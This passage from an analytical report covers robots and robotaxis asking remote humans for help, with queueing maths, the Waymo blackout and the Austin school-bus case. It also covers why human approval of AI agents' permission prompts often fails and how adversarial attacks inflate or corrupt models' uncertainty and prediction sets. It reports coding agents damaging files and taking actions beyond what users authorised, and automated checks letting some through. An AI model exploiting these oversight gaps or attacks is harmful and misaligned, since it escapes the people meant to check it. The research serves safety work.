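City officials said at the same hearing that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* quotes a text message about a blocked fire truck that the mayor sent at 5:46 PM, nine minutes before Waymo suspended service. He sent four more messages about stuck cars over the next three hours. There were probably more cases, since SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged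 that the city's records do not fully show the effect on emergency crews.

The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

### Why waiting in the road is a hazard

A self-driving car that waits for an answer in a junction blocks traffic, whereas a household robot that waits usually does little harm. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this affects how regulators should classify the cars. A level 4 vehicle, on the industry's standard scale of automation, has to reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which still relies on a person to step in.

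Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that an Aurora truck whose request for help goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, a car that loses its connection can also pull over, driving on until it finds a suitable place. In the blackout, however, Waymo's cars stood at junctions waiting for confirmation. A slow answer apparently did not trigger the response designed for a lost connection, although the car lacks help in both cases.

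Stopped cars also hold up other cars. Fortune quotes a resident who saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. If five cars are stopped in a row and staff answer the fourth one first, it still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the road clears. Smith suspects that many companies in the industry have no good way to decide which request to answer first, and that this can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

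### Why staff who are usually idle fall behind

The help budget in the previous section assumed that each robot asks for help independently of the others, which makes staffing look easy. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 robots, 70 operators who each take 30 seconds per answer can give 140 answers a minute, or 8,400 an hour.

On a normal day each robot sends one request every 30 minutes. The fleet sends 1,600 an hour, which keeps about 13 operators busy. The number of requests varies from minute to minute, but not by much. Let *n* be the number of robots, *p* the chance that a given robot asks in a given minute, and *ρ* the correlation between any two robots' requests. The variance of the number of requests per minute is

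*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With *n* = 800 and *p* = 1/30, the average is 27 requests a minute. If the robots ask for help independently, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about 5, so even a very busy minute has fewer than 50 requests. The company seems to have far more staff than it needs.

A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation to 32. The average stays at 27, so a manager who looks only at daily totals would see no difference between the two fleets. The same effect appeared in the storeroom example, where a single cause, glare, set off 20 false alarms together.

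A blackout also raises the average request rate, because every robot in the area keeps meeting dark traffic signals. If each robot now asks for help every 3 minutes, the fleet sends 16,000 requests an hour. The operators answer 8,400, so the backlog grows by 7,600 an hour, or about 127 a minute.

The queue cannot grow at that rate for long, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. It levels off when requests arrive at 140 a minute, as fast as the operators answer them. If each robot drives for 3 minutes between requests, 420 moving robots are enough to keep all the operators busy. Another 70 are getting an answer and the remaining 310 are waiting, so nearly half the fleet is standing still. Most of this buildup happens within ten minutes.

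The table shows how the result changes with the time a robot drives between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per hour at first | Operators needed at that rate | Robots waiting once the queue settles | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,600 | 13 | none | none |
| 6 minutes | 8,000 | 67 | almost none | a second or so |
| 3 minutes | 16,000 | 133 | 310 | 2.2 minutes |
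| 1 minute | 48,000 | 400 | 590 | 4.2 minutes |

Requests can rise fivefold, from the first row to the second, with hardly any effect on waiting times. When requests then double, hundreds of robots stop. A company that monitors only response times therefore gets little warning.

Slower answers make the queue much worse. If a confusing scene takes an operator 60 seconds instead of 30, a fleet whose robots each ask for help every 3 minutes ends up with 520 robots waiting more than seven minutes each. Operators are likely to need more time in the same conditions that cause a surge, such as dark junctions, heavy traffic and police directing cars by hand.

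These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't show what happened in the blackout, because Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how many people were answering them.

### How many robots can one operator support?

Fan-out is the largest number of robots that one operator can keep working. Suppose a robot works alone for a time *w* and then needs an operator for a time *s*. One full cycle lasts *w* + *s*, and the operator can help one robot after another during it, so

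fan-out = (*w* + *s*)/*s* = *w*/*s* + 1.

If robots work independently for 30 minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, one operator can support 61 robots. If they work independently for only 3 minutes, one operator can support 7. The invented fleet has about 11 robots per operator, which is manageable on a normal day. In a blackout, its 70 operators could support only 490 robots, so the company would have to take 310 off the road to clear the queue.

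The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot asks just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real requests come at irregular times, so an operator working at the limit always has a queue. The help time *s* must also include the time the operator needs to understand a new scene. If that adds 15 seconds, fan-out drops from 61 to 41 on a normal day and from 7 to 5 in the blackout.

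A company can reduce the danger by letting one group of operators serve several cities. A local power cut then affects only part of the fleet, and operators who would otherwise be answering cars elsewhere can help. But unless the software reserves some operators for the other cities, cars there will also have to wait.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). If all the cars were driving and each answer took 30 seconds, then by the fan-out formula each car would have to go at least 21 minutes between requests, on average, for the agents to keep up. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

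The ratio alone is not enough to conclude that Waymo has too few people, because that depends on how often the cars need them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

Some of their reasons have merit. May Mobility objected that companies count remote sessions in different ways, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called its figures a trade secret and added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. If so, a raw count of requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people. Waymo could still publish the number of requests that an agent had to answer. That number would also help outsiders judge the risk of a surge, because a delivery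 van blocking a car may drive away before an agent answers, but a dark traffic signal is unlikely to come back on that quickly.

The figures that the companies do publish give little information about how often their vehicles ask for help. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. So the reasons for asking have changed, but the total number of requests could have gone up or down.

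Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on how often agents help its cars. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could handle 8,400 requests an hour, and the cars together drive about 24,000 miles each hour, averaged over the week. On those assumptions, agents answer at most about one request for every three miles driven. The public figures are also consistent with a much lower rate, such as one request every 300 miles.

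Waymo bases its staffing on forecasts of requests by city and time of day. These forecasts can anticipate the evening rush but not a fire at a substation. At the March hearing, one Waymo manager told the city that the company can add remote staff as demand rises. Another said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but, KQED reports, could not say how many people it had added.

### Ways to prevent the backlog

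Waymo's filing describes two fixes. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Such an increase is a better trigger than slow answers, because waiting times in the invented fleet hardly change until almost every operator is busy. The alert lets managers act earlier, though it does not by itself shorten the queue.

The second fix lets Waymo mark a whole region as blacked out, so cars there have an explanation for the dark signals and request fewer confirmations. Staff establish once that a power cut is the shared cause of the requests, instead of confirming it at each junction. In the invented fleet, if marking the region removed three requests in four, each robot would drive 12 minutes between requests and 33 operators would be enough. The drawback is that cars cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the four-way-stop rule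 has to be reliable without one.

A company can also limit how many robots can ask for help. Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. It can also call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble was an "operational management failure" and that it should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend service, whereas the queue in the invented fleet is close to its full length after ten minutes. But suspending service does not clear the road at once, because the cars still have to get past the dark signals to reach a depot or a parking space.

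Quicker answers would also help if they remained correct. Markey's office describes a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote operator. Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This may clear a lane before a recovery crew arrives, but during a surge, an operator who is driving one car is not answering requests from the others.

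A California law required companies, by 1 July 2026, to connect first responders who call the emergency hotline to a human operator within 30 seconds. If a single event can fill both the hotline queue and the queue of cars requesting help, the hotline needs its own staff, so that a dispatcher with a blocked ambulance does not have to wait behind hundreds of cars.

Marking blackouts does not help with other disruptions. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked junctions around San Francisco's fireworks show, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours. Several of the cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks could not reach them through the traffic. Waymo blamed "a number of factors", and no public evidence shows that a surge of help requests was one of them. Four days later, the head of the federal road safety agency wrote of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering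 with police, firefighters and paramedics. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for new standards. He wants companies to prove, before they deploy their cars, that they can handle large crowds and changing traffic at major events.

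## Do people check before they answer a robot?

People often approve a machine's requests without checking them properly, so a robot that asks for help may still do harm. One reason is request fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many needless requests. A machine's suggestion can also replace a person's own judgement, even if it is the only request of the day. Asking less often may reduce fatigue, but it doesn't correct a misleading suggestion.

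### Why most requests are false alarms

A safety checker can be accurate and still send mostly needless requests, because real hazards are rare. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checker catches 99% of the dangerous scenes but raises a false alarm in 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 scenes, 100 are dangerous, and the checker sends requests about 99 of them. It also sends requests about 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless scenes. Only 99 of its 5,094 requests, or about one in 50, concern a real hazard.

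An operator who approved every request without reading it would be right 98% of the time, but would also let through every hazard the checker had caught.

| Hazards caught | False alarms in harmless scenes | Requests per 100,000 scenes | Requests about a real hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 5,094 | 1 in 51 |
| 99.9% | 5% | 5,095 | 1 in 51 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 599 | 1 in 6 |

Operators encounter real hazards as a normal part of the job if false alarms are cut to a tenth, but detecting more hazards hardly changes what they see.

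### What false alarms do to attention

Hospital monitors have the same problem. They sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. In intensive care, 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant, according to the systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*.

Researchers at a children's hospital analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses at work. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours.

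A nurse who responds slowly to an alarm may still be paying attention. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, and his colleagues think the nurses were probably using rules of thumb to judge which alarms might be life-threatening. They also suggest that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than the number in the past few hours.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. The study estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation of severe alarms by less than a second and of less severe ones by about 21 seconds. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf".

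These results suggest that people can keep responding to the most urgent requests despite many minor ones, at least when a reliable label distinguishes the two. But people can confirm an alarm without investigating it, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were false.

### When a suggestion replaces a person's own check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed this to limited attention. People give less of it to a question that a machine seems to have settled. A robot that says "This looks like a blanket. May I continue?" suggests an answer, unlike one that asks "What is on the rug?"

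Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study does not show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

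Training does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The group given the original advice scored 84.9%, while the group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did harm only in those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points.

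Supporting evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The harm occurred mainly when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer. In those cases, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to accept a citation and to change their minds. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm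 from biased AI advice.

Some studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting wrong advice in 0.2% of observations. These percentages include cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, whereas the radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions. A low rate may therefore mean that the model was seldom wrong, and doesn't show that people would notice its mistakes.

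A robot that uses conformal prediction can show a set of possible answers instead of one. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment that the researchers preregistered, fixing their analysis in advance. Some participants got no help, some got a list of fixed length, and some got a conformal prediction set, which is short when the model is confident and long when it is unsure. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal sets.

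*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that a person's best strategy for using such a set is "underdefined". A set containing "blanket" and "child", for example, does not show the operator which is more likely. Some sets also omit the right answer, so a robot's question should always include "none of these" as an option.

### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

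Software agents that write code or manage files often ask for permission before they act, much as a cautious robot would. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, or approving them without examining them. Suppose two of every 100 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%. A careful reviewer might reject both dangerous requests and one harmless one, while a careless reviewer rejects three at random. Both approve 97%, but the careful reviewer catches every dangerous request, while the careless one catches only about 3% of them on average.

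Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. So users do push back on some requests, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of file damage by agents partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

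The best way to find out whether people check is to plant a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

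The decline is consistent with request fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before a long series of prompts could have tired them, so most of the problem would have remained with fewer prompts.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code was not their own. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Noticing a dangerous line of code is also a different task from recognising a child in a video image, so the 13.6% figure does not directly apply to robot operators.

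### The wrong answer in Austin

The Waymo mentioned in the previous section passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 after receiving a wrong remote answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account.

At about 7:55 AM, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it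 followed, but nobody crashed.

The case shows that a robot can stop correctly, ask a sensible question and then break the law because of the answer. It does not show why the agent was wrong, since the NTSB has not determined a probable cause and its account does not include the agent's workload, time on shift or what they could see. Automation bias is not an obvious explanation, because the car had stopped and its question did not suggest that it was safe to continue.

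The car also had no effective protection against the wrong answer. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car that is unsure enough to ask for help may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

Remote answers are probably not the only reason that Waymo cars pass school buses. Waymo said a software issue contributed to earlier cases (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). In November 2026, the federal road safety agency began to examine whether the company's software fix was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. The review covers 2,895 cars (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*).

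### How wrong answers weaken the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. To drop that assumption, let *h* be the share of tasks in which the robot asks for help, and *η* the share of those tasks in which the person gives a wrong answer. A task can fail because the prediction set omits the right option, which happens in at most a share ε of tasks. It can also fail because the robot asks and gets a wrong answer, which happens in a share *hη*. The total failure rate cannot be greater than the sum of these two shares, so

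success rate ≥ 1 − ε − *hη*.

The numbers below are invented. They compare a tolerant setting with a strict one that makes the robot ask much more often.

| Setting | ε | Help rate *h* | Wrong answers *η* | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant, careful staff | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 84.6% |
| Strict, equally careful staff | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 93.6% |
| Strict, overloaded staff | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 81.0% |

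The strict setting gives a better guarantee than the tolerant one if staff stay careful, but a worse one if the extra requests raise the share of wrong answers to 20%. The two guarantees are equal when about 15% of answers under the strict setting are wrong. The formula gives only a minimum, so a lower guarantee does not necessarily mean a lower success rate in practice.

The average can also be low even when staff make the errors that matter most. In the base-rate example, an operator who approves everything lets every hazard through but answers only 99 of 5,094 requests wrongly, so *η* is about 2%, which looks like careful work. A designer therefore has to measure *m*, the share of real hazards that staff wrongly approve, separately.

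If *m* is 20%, the checker misses one of the 100 hazards in the example and staff approve about 20 more. A less sensitive checker might catch only 95% of hazards but cut false alarms from 5% to 1%. It would miss five hazards and send 1,094 requests instead of 5,094. If the lighter workload reduced *m* to 5%, staff would approve about five more hazards, so about 10 would get through instead of 21. If *m* stayed at 20%, the total would rise to 24. The less sensitive checker is safer only if staff use the extra time to check.

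### Sending fewer requests

Anthropic has tested a way to reduce false alarms in Claude Code's auto mode. A quick check screens each risky action and blocks it when in doubt, then a slower check re-examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

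Auto mode normally sends a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. Suppose instead that every flagged action went to a person and that one action in 1,000 was dangerous. Without the second check, about one in 92 requests would involve a real danger; with it, one in six would. But the second check also lets some dangers through. To make up for those, staff would have to catch about an eighth more of the rest, for instance 90% instead of 80%.

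Another way to reduce requests for approval is to limit the harm that an unapproved action could do. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Similarly, a robot might work without asking inside a fenced area that people cannot enter.

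Users can also give a standing permission with clear limits. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a stated boundary, such as one folder. The 16 participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" in the ordinary interface, where it covered everything a tool could do. A household robot could ask once for permission to carry cold drinks through the living room, and still ask before carrying hot ones.

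Removing requests at random would not help much. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. This fatigue was an assumption, but the finding supports ranking requests by expected loss, as in the earlier example with 15 requests a day. The hospital studies also suggest that people respond to a high-severity label if the software does not apply it to everything.

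Guidance on handling requests may also help, but perhaps only modestly. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses received a manual on managing alarms, and the share of alarms they dealt with effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The study compared results before and after the manual, so other changes on the wards may also have contributed.

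### Showing what would happen

A person cannot judge a request well if it leaves out the reason for concern. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with software agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor but wants the raw invoice data kept private. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice data.

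The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
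| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, stating the consequence could have led to anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log to four points more.

The equivalent for a robot would be to replace "Approve this route?" with "This route takes hot tea within half a metre of what may be a child." The operator would then know what to look for in the picture.

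People took twice as long to answer with the better interface as with the short description, so the same staff could answer only half as many requests. They also refused more harmless requests. If the same rates applied to the 4,995 false alarms in the base-rate example, false stops would rise from about 415 to 709, while real hazards approved would fall from 54 to 24. The rates might be worse in practice. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who expect a hazard in only one request out of 50 may look less carefully.

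### Asking for the person's judgement first

An operator who says what they see before the robot shows its guess has at least looked at the picture. The evidence that answering first improves decisions is mixed. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors who received AI advice, whether before or after forming their own opinion, did better than doctors with conventional resources. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but still abandoned 23 correct answers.

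*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical safeguard. The person first lists every answer they consider plausible. The software then removes options that look very unlikely and adds likely ones the person missed, using one threshold for options on the person's list and another for the rest.

The researchers calibrate one threshold on past cases in which the person's list contained the right answer, and the other on cases in which it did not. The software then removes the right answer from at most a chosen share of the lists that contain it, and adds it to at least another chosen share of the lists that lack it. For the shape on the rug, an operator who wrote "blanket or dog" might get back "blanket or child".

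People may change how they answer once they know that software will correct them, so Noorani and colleagues also give a version that adjusts the thresholds after each case. This version needs the correct answer every time. A robot could often get it by taking a closer look, but not if it had already left the room.

### Planted tests and second answers

A company can measure how carefully its staff check by mixing planted hazards into their work, as Anthropic did with its testers. Real hazards are too rare for this, and nobody may notice when an operator approves one. The tests must not endanger anyone, so a robot company could show operators recorded scenes that are not connected to a moving robot.

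A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If an operator misses five of 50 planted hazards, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Planting hazards also means operators encounter them more often, which might help them stay alert, but Anthropic's study did not test this.

For severe hazards, the robot could ask two people and continue only if both say it is safe. If each wrongly approves 10% of hazards and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1%. But if half of each person's errors come from a blurred image that misleads them both, both will approve about 5%. The second person should therefore answer without seeing the first reply and, if possible, look at the scene from another camera.

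Anthropic's results show that the value of a second check depends on which errors it catches. The human testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the automated check allowed 116. If each command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have got through. The automated check would therefore have stopped 800 of the commands that the testers approved, while the testers would have stopped only six of those that the automated check allowed.

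Having two agents answer a request takes twice as much staff time, so a company can do it for only a small share of requests. Requests about stopped school buses are good candidates, because waiting behind a bus usually takes less than a minute and passing it could kill a child. If two answers had been required, the Waymo in Austin would have waited until a second agent had also looked at the bus.

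## Can an attacker stop a robot by raising its measured uncertainty?

An attacker can make an image classifier much less certain by changing an image so slightly that people would hardly notice. A robot that used the classifier to decide when to ask for help might then stop or ask about harmless objects. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on classifiers, but the closest robot experiments measured failed tasks, not extra help requests.

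### Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two attacks on a model's uncertainty. An overconfidence attack lowers it so that people or software accept answers they should have checked, while an underconfidence attack raises it so that they discard good answers or check them needlessly. The paper classes underconfidence attacks as a threat to availability, because the system stops being useful even though its answers may still be right.

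Both attacks have the same objective. Let *x* be the image, *δ* the attacker's change to it, *U* the measured uncertainty and *r* the largest change allowed. The attacker looks for the *δ* that achieves

minimum of *γ* × *U*(*x* + *δ*), with ‖*δ*‖ < *r*.

Setting *γ* = 1 gives the overconfidence attack. Setting *γ* = −1 gives the underconfidence attack, because minimizing −*U* maximizes *U*. The formula does not include the right answer, so the attacker does not need to know what the picture shows.

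In one of their examples, an attacker raises the uncertainty of a system that outlines tumours, and doctors spend time on scans that needed no extra attention. A robot's remote staff would face the same problem. However, the 2023 experiments covered only overconfidence attacks. In a follow-up, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) describe underconfidence attackers as trying to "flood" the decision-making system. They estimate the lowest and highest uncertainty an attacker can reach for each image, which covers both kinds of attack.

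### Damaging confidence without changing the labels

An attacker can make a model's confidence scores unreliable without changing any of its labels, as Galil and El-Yaniv showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). A classifier is usually less confident about images near the boundary between two labels, so their attack moves correctly labelled images closer to the boundary and wrongly labelled ones farther away. If a change would alter the label, the attack tries a smaller change.

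In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attacker could see the labels given by a model called EfficientNetB0 but not the model's inner workings, and used ten other models as stand-ins. The attack left the model's accuracy at 77.67%, but it raised the error rate among the answers a user would accept, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, from 6.9% to 30.1%. For a model with the same design as the stand-ins, that error rate rose from 7.0% to 45.7%.

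A robot with such scores would ask for help with objects it had identified correctly and act without asking on those it had misidentified. A company that monitored only accuracy would not notice. The full attack requires knowing which labels are right, but an attacker who only wants to stop the robot can lower the confidence of every answer.

In the tea example, suppose an attack lowers the score for "blanket" from 0.93 to 0.70 and raises the score for "child" to 0.25. The robot's best guess is still "blanket", but it keeps every answer that scores at least 0.20, so its prediction set now holds two answers and it asks for help.

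### Attacks that enlarge prediction sets

Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack called OPSA to make prediction sets as large as possible. If *s*ₖ is the model's score for answer *k* and *s*₀ its score for the right answer, the attack maximises

the sum over all answers *k* of *σ*((*s*ₖ − *s*₀)/*T*).

The function *σ* rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *T* sets how sharply it rises. The sum is roughly the number of answers that score at least as high as the right one. The attacker does not need to know the conformal threshold or the error rate ε, because neither appears in the sum.

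Bao and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide in ten classes, with a coverage target of 90%. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. All the models had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images to resist attacks. The training methods differ mainly in how they generate those images and penalise errors.

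A planner like KnowNo asks for help when a set holds more than one answer. Bao and colleagues report average set sizes rather than the share of such sets, but the minimum share can be calculated from the average. The share is lowest if every set with more than one answer holds all ten, and in that case an average of 7.29 means that 70% of sets hold more than one answer. The last two columns show the results of this calculation for each model.

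| Training method | Average set, clean images | Average set, attacked images | Minimum share with several answers, clean | Minimum share with several answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 7.29 | 11% | 70% |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 | 35% | 39% |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 6% | 34% |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 3% | 49% |
| BETA-AT | 7.06 | 7.34 | 67% | 70% |
| OPSA-AT, trained against this attack | 1.24 | 3.11 | 3% | 23% |

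The attack hardly affected the BETA-AT model, but only because its sets were already very large. A robot using that model would ask about at least two-thirds of clean images. Even the model trained against OPSA had sets two and a half times as large under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its average set grew from 8.4 answers to 32.1.

The attacker does not need a method designed for conformal prediction. Against the FGSM model, a standard attack meant to cause wrong labels enlarged the average set to 7.07, almost as much as OPSA did. An attack that had no access to the model's inner workings and was limited to 1,000 queries per image still enlarged it to 5.38.

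Models without adversarial training do even worse. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) report that these models' sets averaged 1.03 answers for clean CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for clean CIFAR-100 images, but contained nearly all the classes under attack.

These numbers do not translate directly into a robot's help rate, because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, while a robot would normally use a threshold calibrated on clean images. In their experiment, conformal prediction adjusted its threshold to the attacked images, which kept coverage near 90% but made the prediction sets larger.

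With a fixed threshold of 0.20, a set can hold at most five answers, because the scores add up to one. If an attack spread the confidence evenly over ten answers, each would score 0.10 and the set would be empty. KnowNo would ask for help in that case too. But an attack could leave a single wrong answer in the set, and the robot would act on it.

*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example of this with language models. The researchers calibrated the system on clean questions, then put the models under unanimous pressure to choose a wrong answer. When the pressure changed the top answer from right to wrong, 12.1% of the prediction sets contained only that wrong answer. The system would have acted on those answers without asking for help.

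### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker can also corrupt the robot's data before it starts work, which is called poisoning. Poisoning the calibration data can affect every later decision, whereas changing one image affects a single decision.

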